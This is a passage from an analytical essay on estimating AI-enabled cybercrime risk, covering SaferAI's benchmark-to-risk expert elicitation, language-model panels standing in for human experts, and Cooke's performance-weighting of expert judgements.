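2. Break each scenario into the four factors described earlier (actors, attempts, success and damage), and split the probability of success into the steps an attacker must complete.
3. Estimate every input for a baseline world in which AI gives attackers no real help.
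4. Choose a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, to inform each input.
5. Ask experts what value each input would take if attackers had an AI system that could solve a named task.
6. Fit distributions to the answers and combine them by Monte Carlo simulation.

The fifth step is the unusual one, and SaferAI tried it on a single input before building the full models.

### The Cybench pilot

Cybench is a set of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions. Each puzzle's difficulty is measured by its first solve time, which is how long the fastest human team took to solve it. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, chose five puzzles with first solve times from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each one, they asked cybersecurity experts to suppose it was the hardest puzzle a criminal group's AI system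 could solve, and to estimate how likely the group would be to create working malware for an attack on a large company. The experts knew that forecasters in another study had put the probability without AI at 25%.

Nine experts attended a two-hour online workshop in two groups. For each puzzle, they had seven and a half minutes to read about it and write down a probability, five to discuss it with their group, and two and a half to revise their answer. Two experts left halfway through, and SaferAI excluded two others who had misunderstood the question. The table gives the remaining experts' revised answers as percentages.

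| First solve time of the hardest puzzle solved | Group A | Group B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28, 28, 28, 29 | 25.5, 25.5, 30 | 28 |
| 42 minutes | 35, 41, 45, 45 | 27, 28, 28 | 36 |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 32, 40, 45 | 30, 30 | 35 |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 55, 60, 60 | 33, 33 | 48 |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 70, 70, 75 | 38, 38 | 58 |

For the hardest puzzle, members of the same group differ by at most 5 points, but the groups are 32 points apart, and the mean of 58% falls between them. Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so an AI system that solves hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought that puzzles are isolated problems, while developing real malware involves many connected ones, and that few criminals know how to use an AI system well.

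The discussions probably widened this split. One member of group B first answered 75% for the easiest puzzle, then cut this to 30% after hearing the others. Another wrote during the last puzzle that the discussion had persuaded them to think less about how hard a task was and more about whether it resembled a real network. The five final answers may therefore reflect little more than two independent opinions, and a confidence interval that treats all five as independent would be too narrow. If the organisers had divided the same people differently, both groups might have settled on different answers.

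Murray and colleagues concluded that the scenario needed more detail, because experts kept asking how well the company defended itself, how long the attackers had, and whether the AI system solved the puzzle once or reliably. The larger problem was what they call the inference gap between a test result and its meaning in the real world. They think more puzzles of the same kind will not close this gap, and recommend tests that resemble real attacks, uplift studies that compare people with and without AI, and research into why experts disagree about what a test measures. Some participants also felt drawn to keep raising their answers because the puzzles came in order of difficulty.

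### Four questions and two rounds

For the full study, SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. They worked on one of the nine scenarios, in which a criminal group of about ten people attacks a small firm with ransomware, encrypting its files until it pays. Language models supplied the estimates for the other eight scenarios. The pilot's experts had given only single probabilities, but these nine also had to say how uncertain they were.

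The study followed the IDEA protocol, a modified Delphi study whose name stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. For each input and each level of AI ability, an expert answers four questions:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between your lowest and highest values?

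The fourth question lets experts choose a range that seems natural and then say how likely it is to contain the true value, so they don't have to produce a range that is exactly 90% likely to be right. The protocol's designers intend this to reduce overconfidence. If an expert gives a low of 40%, a high of 80% and a best estimate of 65%, with 80% confidence in the range, an analyst can treat 40% and 80% as the 10th and 90th percentiles.

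SaferAI also defined "hardest task" more carefully than in the pilot. Under the new definition, the imagined AI system solves the named task, and every easier one, more than 90% of the time, and usually fails at anything harder. The experts made their first estimates separately and wrote down their reasons. Superforecasters then led an online discussion of the main disagreements, and the experts revised their answers individually afterward. The protocol does not require them to agree or change their minds.

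Each expert had to estimate ten inputs at five levels of ability, or 50 sets of answers per round, and some answers suggest tiredness or confusion. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently without considering it. Another gave the same value at every level of ability.

Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, with an average of 0.38. They interpret a low correlation as a possible sign of overconfidence or underconfidence, but it does not test calibration. An expert who has a good reason to disagree with the group should give a narrow range, and, as they acknowledge, the whole group could be far from the truth.

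### One input from the answers to the result

The well-documented estimate mentioned earlier is the baseline for one step of the ransomware scenario, getting the attackers' software to run on the firm's computers. The best guess is 50%, with a 90% credible interval of 20% to 90%. An outside specialist reviewed each baseline model, and SaferAI usually accepted the specialist's suggested changes.

In one experiment, Murray and colleagues replaced three of the twelve probabilities in a model with false ones and warned the reviewer that some values might be wrong. For this step, they raised the best guess to 85% and the interval to 60–95%. The reviewer thought this was too high and suggested 60%, with a range of 40–80%. Murray and colleagues count this as a success because 60% is closer to the original value than to the false one. But the reviewer's range is little more than half as wide as SaferAI's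 original range, and nobody asked the reviewer for an estimate before showing them a number. The reviewer caught a large error in the best guess, but the review provides little support for the width of the interval.

SaferAI then fits distributions to the estimates, using beta distributions for probabilities because they stay between 0 and 1 and can skew in either direction. It treats the best guess as the mode, the distribution's highest point, citing research finding that experts asked for a central value tend to report the mode.

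A beta distribution has only two adjustable numbers, but an expert's best guess and the two ends of their interval make three. Suppose the best guess is 50% and the 5th and 95th percentiles are 20% and 90%. A beta distribution that peaks at 50% is symmetrical, so it can't have those percentiles. One that does have them peaks at about 62%. The analyst therefore gets a mean of 50% by keeping the best guess, or 57% by keeping the interval. If an expert then says that a strong AI system would raise the mean to 75%, this step multiplies the risk by 1.5 in the first case and by 1.3 in the second. Over five such steps, the analyst's choice would change the baseline probability of the whole attack by a factor of almost two.

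In discussing this step, experts disagreed partly about whose success they were averaging. Some argued that AI would mainly help weaker groups and so raise the average. Others replied that weaker groups may carry out few of the attacks. Suppose AI raises the weaker groups' success rate from 40% to 60%, and they are 80% of all groups but make 20% of the attempts. The average across groups then rises by 16 percentage points, but the average across attempts, which the formula requires, rises by 4.

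For counts and losses, such as attempts a year or damage in dollars, SaferAI uses the PERT distribution, a rescaled beta distribution with a minimum *a*, a mode *m* and a maximum *b*. Its mean is

$$\frac{a + 4m + b}{6}$$

The analyst keeps *m* at the expert's best guess and adjusts *a* and *b* until the percentiles match the expert's range as closely as possible. For the earlier range of 2 to 50 attempts, with a best guess of 10, the closest PERT distribution runs from 0 to about 90 and has a mean of 22, compared with 16 for the lognormal. The PERT mean is higher because 10 is the mode, whereas the lognormal has 10 as its median and peaks at about 4. Ruling out more than about 90 attempts does little harm, because attempts depend on people's time, but a fixed maximum is a serious limitation for damage, where rare disasters may account for much of the expected loss.

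In each run, the simulation picks one of the nine experts at random, draws every input from that expert's distributions, and multiplies them. It can multiply the probabilities of an attack's steps because the experts estimated each step on the assumption that the previous one had succeeded. Drawing all inputs from the same expert preserves the connections between that expert's answers. Suppose expert A thinks AI would double three of the inputs and expert B thinks it would change none of them. The total is then either eight times the baseline or equal to it, with an average of 4.5 times the baseline. If each input came from a randomly chosen expert instead, the average would be 1.5³, or about 3.4, and most runs would combine the two experts' answers into a view that neither holds.

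### Inputs that do not respond to AI

SaferAI does not ask experts how AI would change steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time. In the ransomware model, for instance, attackers who have got into a small firm's systems have a baseline 90% chance of collecting its files. The rule saves the experts' time, and any one of these steps could raise the probability of the whole attack by at most 18%, the relative increase from 85% to 100%. But the increases multiply, so four steps that each rise from 85% to 100% would nearly double that probability.

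The models also assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI system and that defenders do not improve in response. Murray and colleagues justify the first assumption by noting that people still bypass the safeguards of leading systems, and the second by citing research finding that attackers adopt AI faster than defenders. They suggest adding a probability that attackers gain access once safeguards improve. Until someone does so, the results describe what an unguarded system could do against today's defences rather than forecast what will happen.

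### Results at baseline, current and saturated levels

Murray and colleagues calculate the expected yearly loss at three levels of AI capability. The baseline has no useful AI. The "current" level represents the best systems of October 2025, which have since been surpassed. At the saturated level, an AI system reliably solves almost everything in the benchmarks. Murray and colleagues describe the results as illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

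In seven of the nine models, expected loss is higher at the current level than at the baseline, and higher still at the saturated level. The largest relative increase from the baseline to the current level is for phishing by amateurs. No single one of the four factors drives the increase in every model, and the number of attempts per actor is never the most important. In the ransomware model that the human experts worked on, expected loss rises with every step up in task difficulty on either benchmark.

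The human experts' distribution for the total has such a long upper tail that its mean lies above its 75th percentile. More than three-quarters of the simulated outcomes are therefore milder than the headline mean, which a minority of very bad outcomes pulls up. A lognormal distribution has a mean above its 75th percentile only if its 90% credible interval spans a factor of more than 85.

In almost all of the models, the distributions also widen as AI becomes more capable. The experts disagree more about counts and losses than about probabilities, and their disagreement about counts and losses grows with the difficulty of the task. This makes sense, because nobody has yet watched criminals use a system that solves the hardest tasks. The experts may disagree less about probabilities simply because probabilities cannot exceed 100%.

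Widening a distribution can by itself raise the expected loss, as with the overconfident expert on attempts. SaferAI reports uplift as a ratio of means, so part of any increase may come from experts being less sure rather than from a belief that AI would help attackers more. A regulator who cares about expected loss should count both parts, but more research could shrink the part that comes from uncertainty.

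The same effect helps explain why current AI seems to reduce expected loss in two of the cyber models, those for ransomware against large firms and state espionage. The estimates for these came from language models, whose ranges were narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, which lowered the means. Their output also included the argument that current AI tools would sometimes mislead skilled attackers, and Murray and colleagues think both causes contributed.

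### Which inputs the uncertainty comes from

To see which factors contribute most to the uncertainty, Murray and colleagues calculate Borgonovo indices. Let *f*(*y*) be the distribution of total loss, and *f*(*y* | *x*) its distribution once somebody has revealed that a particular input equals *x*. The index is half the area between the two curves, averaged over the possible values of *x*:

$$\delta = \frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\int \left|f(y) - f(y \mid x)\right| dy\right]$$

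An index of 0 means that learning the input's value would not change the distribution of the total. The closer the index is to 1, the more the distribution would change. Unlike a share of the variance, the index reflects the whole shape of the distribution, so a few extreme results cannot dominate it. The index therefore suits models with such long tails.

Murray and colleagues find that the four factors contribute about equally to the uncertainty. Measuring the success rate perfectly would therefore leave most of it in place, as in the invented example of 20 criminal groups.

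The method may partly explain the near-equality. In the invented example, damage contributed almost three times as much as the success rate to the variance in the logarithm of yearly harm, but its Borgonovo index is only twice as high (about 0.28 against 0.14). Drawing all of a run's inputs from one expert can narrow the differences further. If a simulated run has an unusually high number of actors, it probably came from a pessimistic expert, whose other inputs will be high as well. Learning the number of actors then changes the distribution of the total partly by revealing which expert the simulation picked. An analyst could separate the input's own effect from the effect of the choice of expert by calculating the indices for each expert.

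### What solving a task implies

The method depends on experts being able to infer a great deal from one benchmark task. To estimate the value of an input given that an AI system solves the task, an expert has to judge what else such a system could do, and then how much criminals would gain from those abilities.

A single probability from each expert does not show what two experts disagree about. Suppose both pilot groups thought that criminals would succeed 75% of the time with a broadly capable AI system and 35% of the time with one that is good only at puzzles. Group A's answer of 70% would then imply an 88% chance that a system that solves the hardest puzzle is broadly capable, and group B's answer of 38% would imply an 8% chance. More varied tests of the AI system could settle that disagreement. But if the groups instead agreed about the system and disagreed about criminals' ability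 to use it, more tests of the system would not help, and an uplift study would be more useful. Asking for the two judgements separately would double the number of questions but show which evidence to collect.

Some inputs have little to do with any benchmark task. In the ransomware study, experts discussed how AI would affect the number of criminal groups, and some argued that the main barrier to entry was acceptance by an established ransomware gang. One such gang had asked newcomers for a deposit of one bitcoin. The experts also had to judge whether an AI system good at coding would also be good at negotiating a ransom. Some thought these abilities had improved together in older systems but that newer training methods had weakened the link. SaferAI had no benchmark for social skills, so it used the hacking benchmarks for these inputs too.

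The assumption that tasks have a fixed order of difficulty also causes problems. In the pilot, two of the three remaining members of group A gave a lower probability for the two-hour puzzle than for the 42-minute one, and one of them explained that the longer puzzle was more tedious than creative. These answers don't fit the question SaferAI meant to ask, because a system that solves the longer puzzle can also solve the shorter one and so cannot be less useful. The experts were evidently judging the individual puzzle rather than the system's overall ability.

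Real AI systems do not solve tasks in order of difficulty either. The second benchmark, BountyBench, consists of real software flaws for which companies had paid a reward. It has no difficulty ranking, so SaferAI had a language model rank its 47 tasks. The best system with published results had solved five of them, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st. To set the system's level, SaferAI added up these ranks to get 113, then found the longest run of tasks, starting from the easiest, whose ranks add up to no more than that. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so SaferAI treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder. The experts gave their estimates for a system that solves tasks in order of difficulty, but the real one had solved only two of those 14 tasks, along with three much harder ones.

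The human experts considered only five tasks from each benchmark, so SaferAI then had to move to the nearest of those tasks that was no harder. For BountyBench, it chose one that the text of Murray and colleagues ranks 13th but their table ranks 16th. If the table is right, SaferAI should have chosen the task ranked 3rd, and the experts' estimate for current AI is based on too high a level. For Cybench, the estimate is based on too low a level. The best system had solved about 20 puzzles, but the nearest task that the experts had considered was ranked 11th, with a first solve time of 11 minutes instead of the 20th task's 45.

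### After a benchmark is saturated

SaferAI wanted a mapping that could be reused for new AI systems. Once experts have said what solving a task implies, an analyst can look up the risk from a new system as soon as its scores are available. This works only while scores still differ between systems. In the pilot, criminals have an estimated 58% chance of success with an AI system that solves the hardest puzzle, and the estimate would be the same for a later system that is ten times more capable. The model's highest estimate then becomes a rough lower bound, and the curve that SaferAI drew through the experts' answers contains no information about risk beyond that point.

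Benchmarks can reach this point quickly. On Cybench, GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the tasks in 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of the 37 it attempted in 2025. Murray and colleagues therefore require a benchmark that the best systems are far from saturating, but such a benchmark has to be replaced regularly, and each replacement needs a new round of elicitation. They say one scenario takes each expert up to a month of part-time work. A high score may also mean that developers trained the system on the benchmark's tasks, in which case the experts' answers would overstate the risk.

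The mapping can become outdated even if the benchmark is not saturated. The experts estimated how much a given ability would help criminals attack small firms in 2025. The same ability will help less once firms have fixed the weaknesses that AI systems find easily, or more if criminals have learned to use it better. Rerunning the benchmark cannot detect either change.

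## Language models in place of human experts

For one ransomware scenario, each of SaferAI's nine experts had to give 50 sets of answers per round. Covering all nine scenarios the same way would have taken about 450 sets per expert per round, and would still have left out links between inputs, such as easier attacks drawing in more attackers. In the discussion of *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI explained that modelling these links would add parameters to estimate and increase the burden on experts. Ten inputs form 45 pairs, and each pair could need its own correlation.

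Few projects can pay for this much expert time. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) write in *Scalable Delphi* that a typical three-round Delphi study takes three to four months. When they gave SaferAI's ransomware questions to language models instead of experts, two rounds took 11 minutes and cost $11 with one model and $76 with another.

### SaferAI's simulated estimators

SaferAI used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to estimate the inputs for the eight scenarios that its human panel did not cover. It also ran the model on the ransomware scenario to compare the model's answers with the panel's.

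Each prompt described one of five personas: a network defender, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, a threat intelligence analyst or a compliance officer. The descriptions also specified a bias. The defender, for example, was supposed to make conservative estimates of what attackers can do. The prompt then supplied the input's baseline value and a fixed series of steps for the model to follow: break the benchmark task into parts, judge their difficulty, make a first estimate, consider what its range implied and give a final answer. A second round did not noticeably improve the estimates in early trials, so SaferAI used only one. A cybersecurity expert then checked all the results for implausible values.

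Murray and colleagues found that the simulated probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. This agreement is less impressive because the prompt gave the baseline and many baselines were high. If a step already succeeds 80% of the time, any two estimates that assume AI helps must both fall between 80% and 100%.

Quantities such as the number of attackers have no such ceiling, and the simulated estimates for them were up to 70% lower than the human ones. These gaps compound because the estimates are multiplied together. If the estimates for actors, attempts and damage were each half the human figure, the expected loss would be an eighth of the human estimate. In some cases, the human panel's estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times the simulated one. Murray and colleagues therefore warn that their results for the other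 scenarios may be too low.

The simulated answers also varied less between personas than the human answers did between experts. The human panel's distribution for total loss had a longer tail when the imagined AI system was more capable, but the simulated distribution showed no such pattern and was narrowest for current AI. Such narrow ranges also lower the mean. If a language model narrowed the earlier range from 2–50 attempts to 5–20 and kept the median at 10, the mean would fall from 16 to 11.

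### Predicting benchmark results

A comparison with nine people cannot show who is right, so Lorenz and Fritz also tested language models on questions with known answers. Their method is a Delphi study in which language models play the five experts and the mediator that summarises the answers between rounds. The final estimate is the panel's average.

The known answers were the success rates of AI agents (AI systems equipped with tools) on three cybersecurity benchmarks. Lorenz and Fritz hid one result at a time and asked a panel to estimate it from the remaining results and short descriptions of the agents. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. The table gives the correlations between estimates and true results from the first version of the paper (February 2026). A correlation of 1 would mean that the estimates, plotted against the true results, lie exactly on a rising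 line.

| Benchmark | Results to predict | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Names and descriptions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 10 agents on 3 types of task | 0.92 | 0.94 | About 0.82 |
| Cybench | 16 agents | 0.87 | 0.95 | Near zero or negative |
| CyberGym | 12 agents | Above 0.94 | Above 0.94 | 0.5 to 0.7 |

The last column shows whether the estimates respond to evidence. A panel given only anonymous numbers could do little more than fill gaps in a sequence. Given the names and descriptions, it could place GPT-4o above o3-mini and below Claude Sonnet 4.5, and arrive at an estimate of about 30%. Descriptions of the agents accounted for most of the improvement on Cybench.

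But some of those descriptions contain hints about the answer. The one for Claude 4 Opus on Cybench mentions its "higher success rate". These hints may explain part of the improvement. Memorised results are a less likely explanation, because when Lorenz and Fritz asked for the Cybench results without any context, the average error was 13 to 19 percentage points, compared with about 5 in the main test.

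They also compared the panels with simple rules. On Cybench and CyberGym, the rule was to predict each agent's score as the average of the other agents' scores. These predictions have a correlation of exactly −1 with the actual scores, because leaving out a high score lowers the average of the rest. If three agents score 49%, 50% and 51%, the rule predicts 50.5%, 50% and 49.5%. The correlation is −1 even though every prediction is within 1.5 percentage points of the actual score.

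### Why benchmark accuracy does not carry over to attackers

Estimates can also correlate perfectly with the true values and still be wrong. If the true values are 5%, 10% and 20% and the estimates are 10%, 20% and 40%, the correlation is 1, but every estimate is twice the true value. An analyst who used these estimates in a risk model would double the expected harm.

For calibration, Lorenz and Fritz also require the stated ranges to contain the true value about as often as their confidence level implies, and they call failure disqualifying. The February version reports no such check. A later revision reports higher correlations, from 0.91 to 0.98, but the stated ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases. The models were good at ranking AI agents but much worse at estimating their own error, and a Monte Carlo simulation depends on both.

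Even if a panel of language models gave well-calibrated estimates of benchmark scores, that would be little evidence that it could estimate attackers' intentions. A panel that sees the scores of similar agents can hardly miss a hidden score by much, but nobody has comparable data on how many criminals took up ransomware after each earlier AI system appeared.

The revision contains a striking example of this. Lorenz and Fritz repeated SaferAI's full ransomware study with both language models. These are the median final estimates for an AI system that solves the hardest benchmark task:

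| Input | Baseline | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | 10 | 27 | 175 | 30 |
| Attempts per actor per year | 200 | 310 | 900 | 400 |

Multiplying the two rows gives 4 times the baseline number of attacks for GPT-5.1, 79 times for Opus 4.1 and 6 times for the human experts. At least one of the two language models must be badly wrong about the attackers, but this could not be seen from their results on Cybench, where their average errors differed by less than half a percentage point.

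SaferAI's finding that language models give lower estimates of quantities than people also does not generalise. Sonnet 4.5's estimates were lower than people's, but Opus 4.1's were much higher, even though both models come from Anthropic.

### Agreement with human panels

The February version's main comparison with people used SaferAI's pilot, in which two groups of experts ended up with very different estimates of how much AI would help criminals write malware. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from group A's by 5.0 percentage points on average, while the two human groups differed by 16.6. Lorenz and Fritz count this as evidence that the model's estimates reflect something real.

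This evidence is weak because the human groups disagreed so much that a model could easily match one group as closely as they matched each other. If GPT-5.1 is within 5.0 points of group A, it must be at least 11.6 points from group B on average, and nobody knows which group was closer to the truth. Opus 4.1 differed from group A by 12.8 points, mostly because its estimates were higher.

The repeat of the full study is more informative because it shows why some answers differed. Fritz also co-authored SaferAI's cyber report, so the two teams overlap. One question was about the average ransom. The briefing listed a payment of $550,000 when a victim pays and a 30% chance that the victim pays, so the question could mean either the $550,000 payment or the average over all successful attacks, which is $165,000. The human experts used $550,000, while four of the five personas started from $165,000,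 with both GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1.

SaferAI's model has a separate step for whether the victim pays, so using $165,000 counts the 30% payment rate twice and makes the ransom 70% too low. This error matches the largest gap SaferAI found with its own estimators, but nothing shows that the two have the same cause.

Discussion made Opus 4.1's estimates worse. Only one of its personas had interpreted the question as intended, and after the mediator's summary it lowered its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000, on the grounds that the first figure was an outlier. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, all ten starting estimates were within 6% of $550,000.

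### Language models as a source of priors

An analyst can also use a language model's distribution as a prior, the starting point for Bayesian updating, and let data correct it. The width of the prior determines how quickly data can do this, and language models seem weakest at setting that width.

In the earlier phishing example, suppose the analyst replaces the one expert with five personas, whose estimates of the click rate average 30% with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. If the analyst uses that spread as the standard deviation of a beta prior, the prior carries as much weight as 524 observed messages, so 54 clicks in 100 real messages raise the estimate only to 34%. The analyst should therefore not base the prior's width on the personas' agreement unless closer agreement has gone with more accurate estimates on earlier questions.

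Lorenz and Fritz instead had the language model do the updating itself. They repeated an expert study of how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea level, and in one version added observations from after 2018. The new observations were close to the earlier trend. Greenland's contribution, for instance, was 0.1 ± 0.6 mm above it. Yet GPT-5.1's median estimate for 2300 under strong warming fell by a fifth, from 1,178 mm to 941 mm.

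Lorenz and Fritz do not claim that a fall of this size is correct, and some of it may be random variation between runs. With Bayesian updating, the analyst would have to state how strongly a few years of melting predict the sea level in 2300, and a critic could challenge that assumption, but no such rule is stated here.

### Shared errors and cheap repetition

Experts on a human panel have read some of the same books, but five personas run on the same language model and share everything it learned in training. If *k* estimates are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of ρ, averaging them is worth as much as averaging this number of independent estimates:

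$$n = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

If the personas' errors have a correlation of 0.9, five personas are equivalent to 1.09 independent estimates and a thousand are equivalent to 1.11. Nine human experts whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 would be equivalent to 2.6. These correlations are invented, but simulated experts do share errors, and eight of ten made the same mistake on the ransom question.

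The differences that do appear between personas may come from the prompt. When Lorenz and Fritz replaced all five specialists with identical superforecasters, the average estimates in the pilot comparison moved by only 2 to 3 percentage points. They conclude that the Delphi structure matters more for calibration than the personas' knowledge. But the pilot's questions have no known answers, so this comparison cannot show what improves calibration. In SaferAI's experience, a second round barely helped, which also counts against their conclusion. A simpler explanation for the small change is that the model estimates in much the same way whichever persona it is given.

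A related flaw is that the confidence interval across the panel narrows as personas are added, even though adding them provides no new information about attackers. If five personas have a standard deviation of 3 points, the usual 95% interval for their average is about ±4 points. With 500 personas and the same spread, it is about ±0.3 points.

The language model making the estimates may also be assessing AI systems like itself. SaferAI used Claude Sonnet 4.5's Cybench score to set the level of "current" AI, then used the same model to estimate how much such an AI system would help criminals. Training that makes a model sound modest or harmless could bias its estimates downwards, while training on excited articles about AI could bias them upwards. The results so far don't consistently point in either direction. Using models from several companies would help expose a bias found in only one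 of them, but not a bias they all learned from similar text.

Language models still have the considerable advantage that they can be questioned repeatedly at little cost. Lorenz and Fritz found the cause of the ransom error by changing the wording and running the panel again, whereas human experts would have remembered their first answers. Even a team that plans to use only human experts could first test its questionnaire on a model panel for a few dollars.

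Full records are also useful, but they only partly explain the estimates. Opus 4.1's intermediate reasoning showed that it had misread the ransom question, but the written reasons that a reader would normally see did not. For the number of actors, both language models cited the same limits, such as law enforcement and a saturated market, but their estimates were 27 and 175. Across 1,862 human and simulated rationales, Lorenz and Fritz found that the kinds of reasoning used explained only 1.8% more of the variation in estimated uplift than the panel and the question did.

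The most promising argument for using language models in place of experts is that they can answer far more test questions than people can. An analyst could test a model on hundreds of questions with known answers and use the results to decide how much to widen its ranges. The questions would have to resemble the inputs being estimated, such as numbers of criminals and sizes of losses. The analyst would also have to repeat the test whenever the model changed.

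### Elicited or assigned

One could reasonably call these distributions elicited, because they come from a set procedure, the analyst does not choose the numbers directly, and anyone with the prompts and the same model version can check them.

An elicited distribution represents what experts believe, but when a language model replaces the experts, no expert holds the belief. The analyst chooses the model, writes the personas, words the questions and can rerun everything until the answer looks sensible. Choosing Opus 4.1 instead of GPT-5.1 multiplies the estimated number of attacks by 19. A choice that affects the estimate this much is part of the analyst's judgement, even if an elaborate procedure follows it.

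A distribution that comes from a language model is therefore better called "assigned" than "elicited", at least until the language model has a good record on similar questions. The analyst should defend the distribution as an assumption, publish the prompts and every run, and show how the distribution changes with a different language model. By this standard, eight of SaferAI's nine cyber risk models use assigned distributions for the effects of AI. The ninth, which covers ransomware against small firms, uses elicited ones.

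## Testing judged inputs against outcomes and trials

Nobody can yet check an expert's estimate of how many people would use an AI system to attack someone. But analysts can test the expert with questions that analysts already know the answers to, and they can replace some estimates with measurements. In 2025, a team in Massachusetts measured how much AI systems help beginners in a biology laboratory, and 77 forecasters predicted the result before seeing it.

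### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke's classical model is a widely used way of checking experts. An analyst asks each expert the questions that the risk model needs answered and some seed questions from the same field. The analyst knows the answers to the seed questions, or soon will, but the expert does not. In a study of cybercrime, a seed question might ask for the total losses in an official report that is about to come out. For every question, the expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) describe this as treating experts as statistical hypotheses, which means that data can provide evidence against them.

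The analyst then scores each expert for calibration, which Cooke calls statistical accuracy. For a well-calibrated expert, about 5% of the true answers fall below the 5th percentile, 45% between the 5th percentile and the median, 45% between the median and the 95th percentile, and 5% above that. Write *p* for these expected shares, *s* for the shares the expert actually gets, and *N* for the number of seed questions. The mismatch is

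$$D = 2N\sum_{i=1}^{4} s_i \ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}$$

The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a mismatch at least this large by chance. The analyst calculates it using a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

An expert could do well on this score by always giving enormous ranges, so the analyst also scores how informative the ranges are. The comparison is with a background distribution, usually uniform or log-uniform, that covers all the experts' answers to a question. If *r* is the share of the background distribution in each of the four bands, the information score is

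$$I = \sum_{i=1}^{4} p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{r_i}$$

averaged over the questions. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores. Experts whose statistical accuracy is below a cut-off get no weight, and the analyst sets the cut-off where the combined distribution scores best.

Suppose three experts answer ten seed questions. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that each question's background distribution is uniform from 0 to 100 after rescaling, and that all three experts always give a median of 50.

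| Expert | 90% credible interval | True answers in each band | Statistical accuracy | Information | Weight without a cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 to 70 | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 89% |
| B | 45 to 55 | 2, 3, 2, 3 | 0.014 | 1.76 | 6% |
| C | 10 to 90 | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.55 | 0.04 | 5% |

For expert A, the mismatch is 20 × (0.1 ln 2 + 0.4 ln 0.89 + 0.5 ln 1.11), or 1.5. A calibrated expert would do at least this badly 68% of the time, so A's statistical accuracy is 0.68. Expert B's ranges are three times as informative as A's, but half of the true answers fall outside them, so B's statistical accuracy is about fifty times lower than A's. Expert C is well calibrated, but C's ranges are almost uninformative. Excluding experts whose statistical accuracy is below 0.05 removes B and raises A's weight to 95%.

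An overconfident expert can do well on a test of only ten questions. The expert in the earlier example, whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 70% of the time, has a 38% chance of missing at most two of the ten. With one miss on each side and the other eight evenly split, the score would be 0.83, the highest possible on ten questions.

### Performance weights on new questions

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, collected 33 studies that used the classical model between 2006 and early 2015, for clients such as the British government and the US Department of Homeland Security. The panels had 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 seed questions. In a later review of the same studies, Colson and Cooke report that fewer than a third of the experts were statistically accurate. In seven studies, even the best expert failed the test of statistical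 accuracy at the 5% level.

Performance weights outperformed equal weights on the seed questions in 32 of the 33 studies, but this proves little because the analysts had fitted the weights to those same answers. The true answers to the questions of interest rarely become known, so Colson and Cooke split the seed questions instead. They calculated weights from 80% of them, tested the combined distribution on the other 20%, and repeated this for every possible split. Performance weights gave a higher product of the two scores in 26 studies. If the two kinds of weight were equally good, the chance of this happening in 26 or more studies would be about 1 in 1,000.

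But the advantage came from narrower ranges, not better calibration. On the held-out questions, performance weights were about twice as informative as equal weights, but their statistical accuracy was only about 75% as high. Colson and Cooke consider this loss small because the accuracy scores of experts on a single panel often differ by a factor of 10,000. That is fair as a comparison of experts, but for an analyst whose estimate of expected harm depends on a long upper tail, a range that is too narrow is worse than one that is too wide. Such an analyst could reasonably prefer equal weights on the same figures.

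The 33 studies provide clearer evidence against averaging experts' percentiles, the rule that turned two experts' intervals of 1 to 10 and 100 to 1,000 into 51 to 505. Colson and Cooke cite an analysis by Bamber and colleagues in which the distributions from this rule failed the calibration test at the 5% level in 18 of the 33 studies. This supports averaging experts' probabilities instead.

Robert Clemen was the first to question whether performance weights work on new questions. He left out one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and tested them on that question. Performance weights won in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be due to chance. Lin and Cheng extended his test and found a significant advantage across a set of 28 studies but none across a larger set of 40.

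Cooke replied that leaving out one question at a time is unfair to performance weights, using a coin as an example. One expert puts the chance of heads at 80% and another at 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they deserve equal weights, and the combined forecast is 50%. If the analyst leaves out one tail, the remaining tosses favour the first expert by four to one, so the combined forecast gives the missing tail only a 32% chance. Likewise, a missing head gets only 32%. The effect is real, but it is strongest when heads and tails are equal, as in this example. With seven heads and three tails, leaving one toss out would hardly change the forecast.

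Some doubts remain about performance weighting. Different teams' programs for the same model gave different results, and Colson and Cooke could confirm an exact match with the standard software for only one of them. Cooke also has an interest in the success of his own method. Performance weights cannot help much if no expert on the panel judges well, and their advantage on held-out questions was larger in studies where the best expert was well calibrated.

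### Elicitation with and without experts

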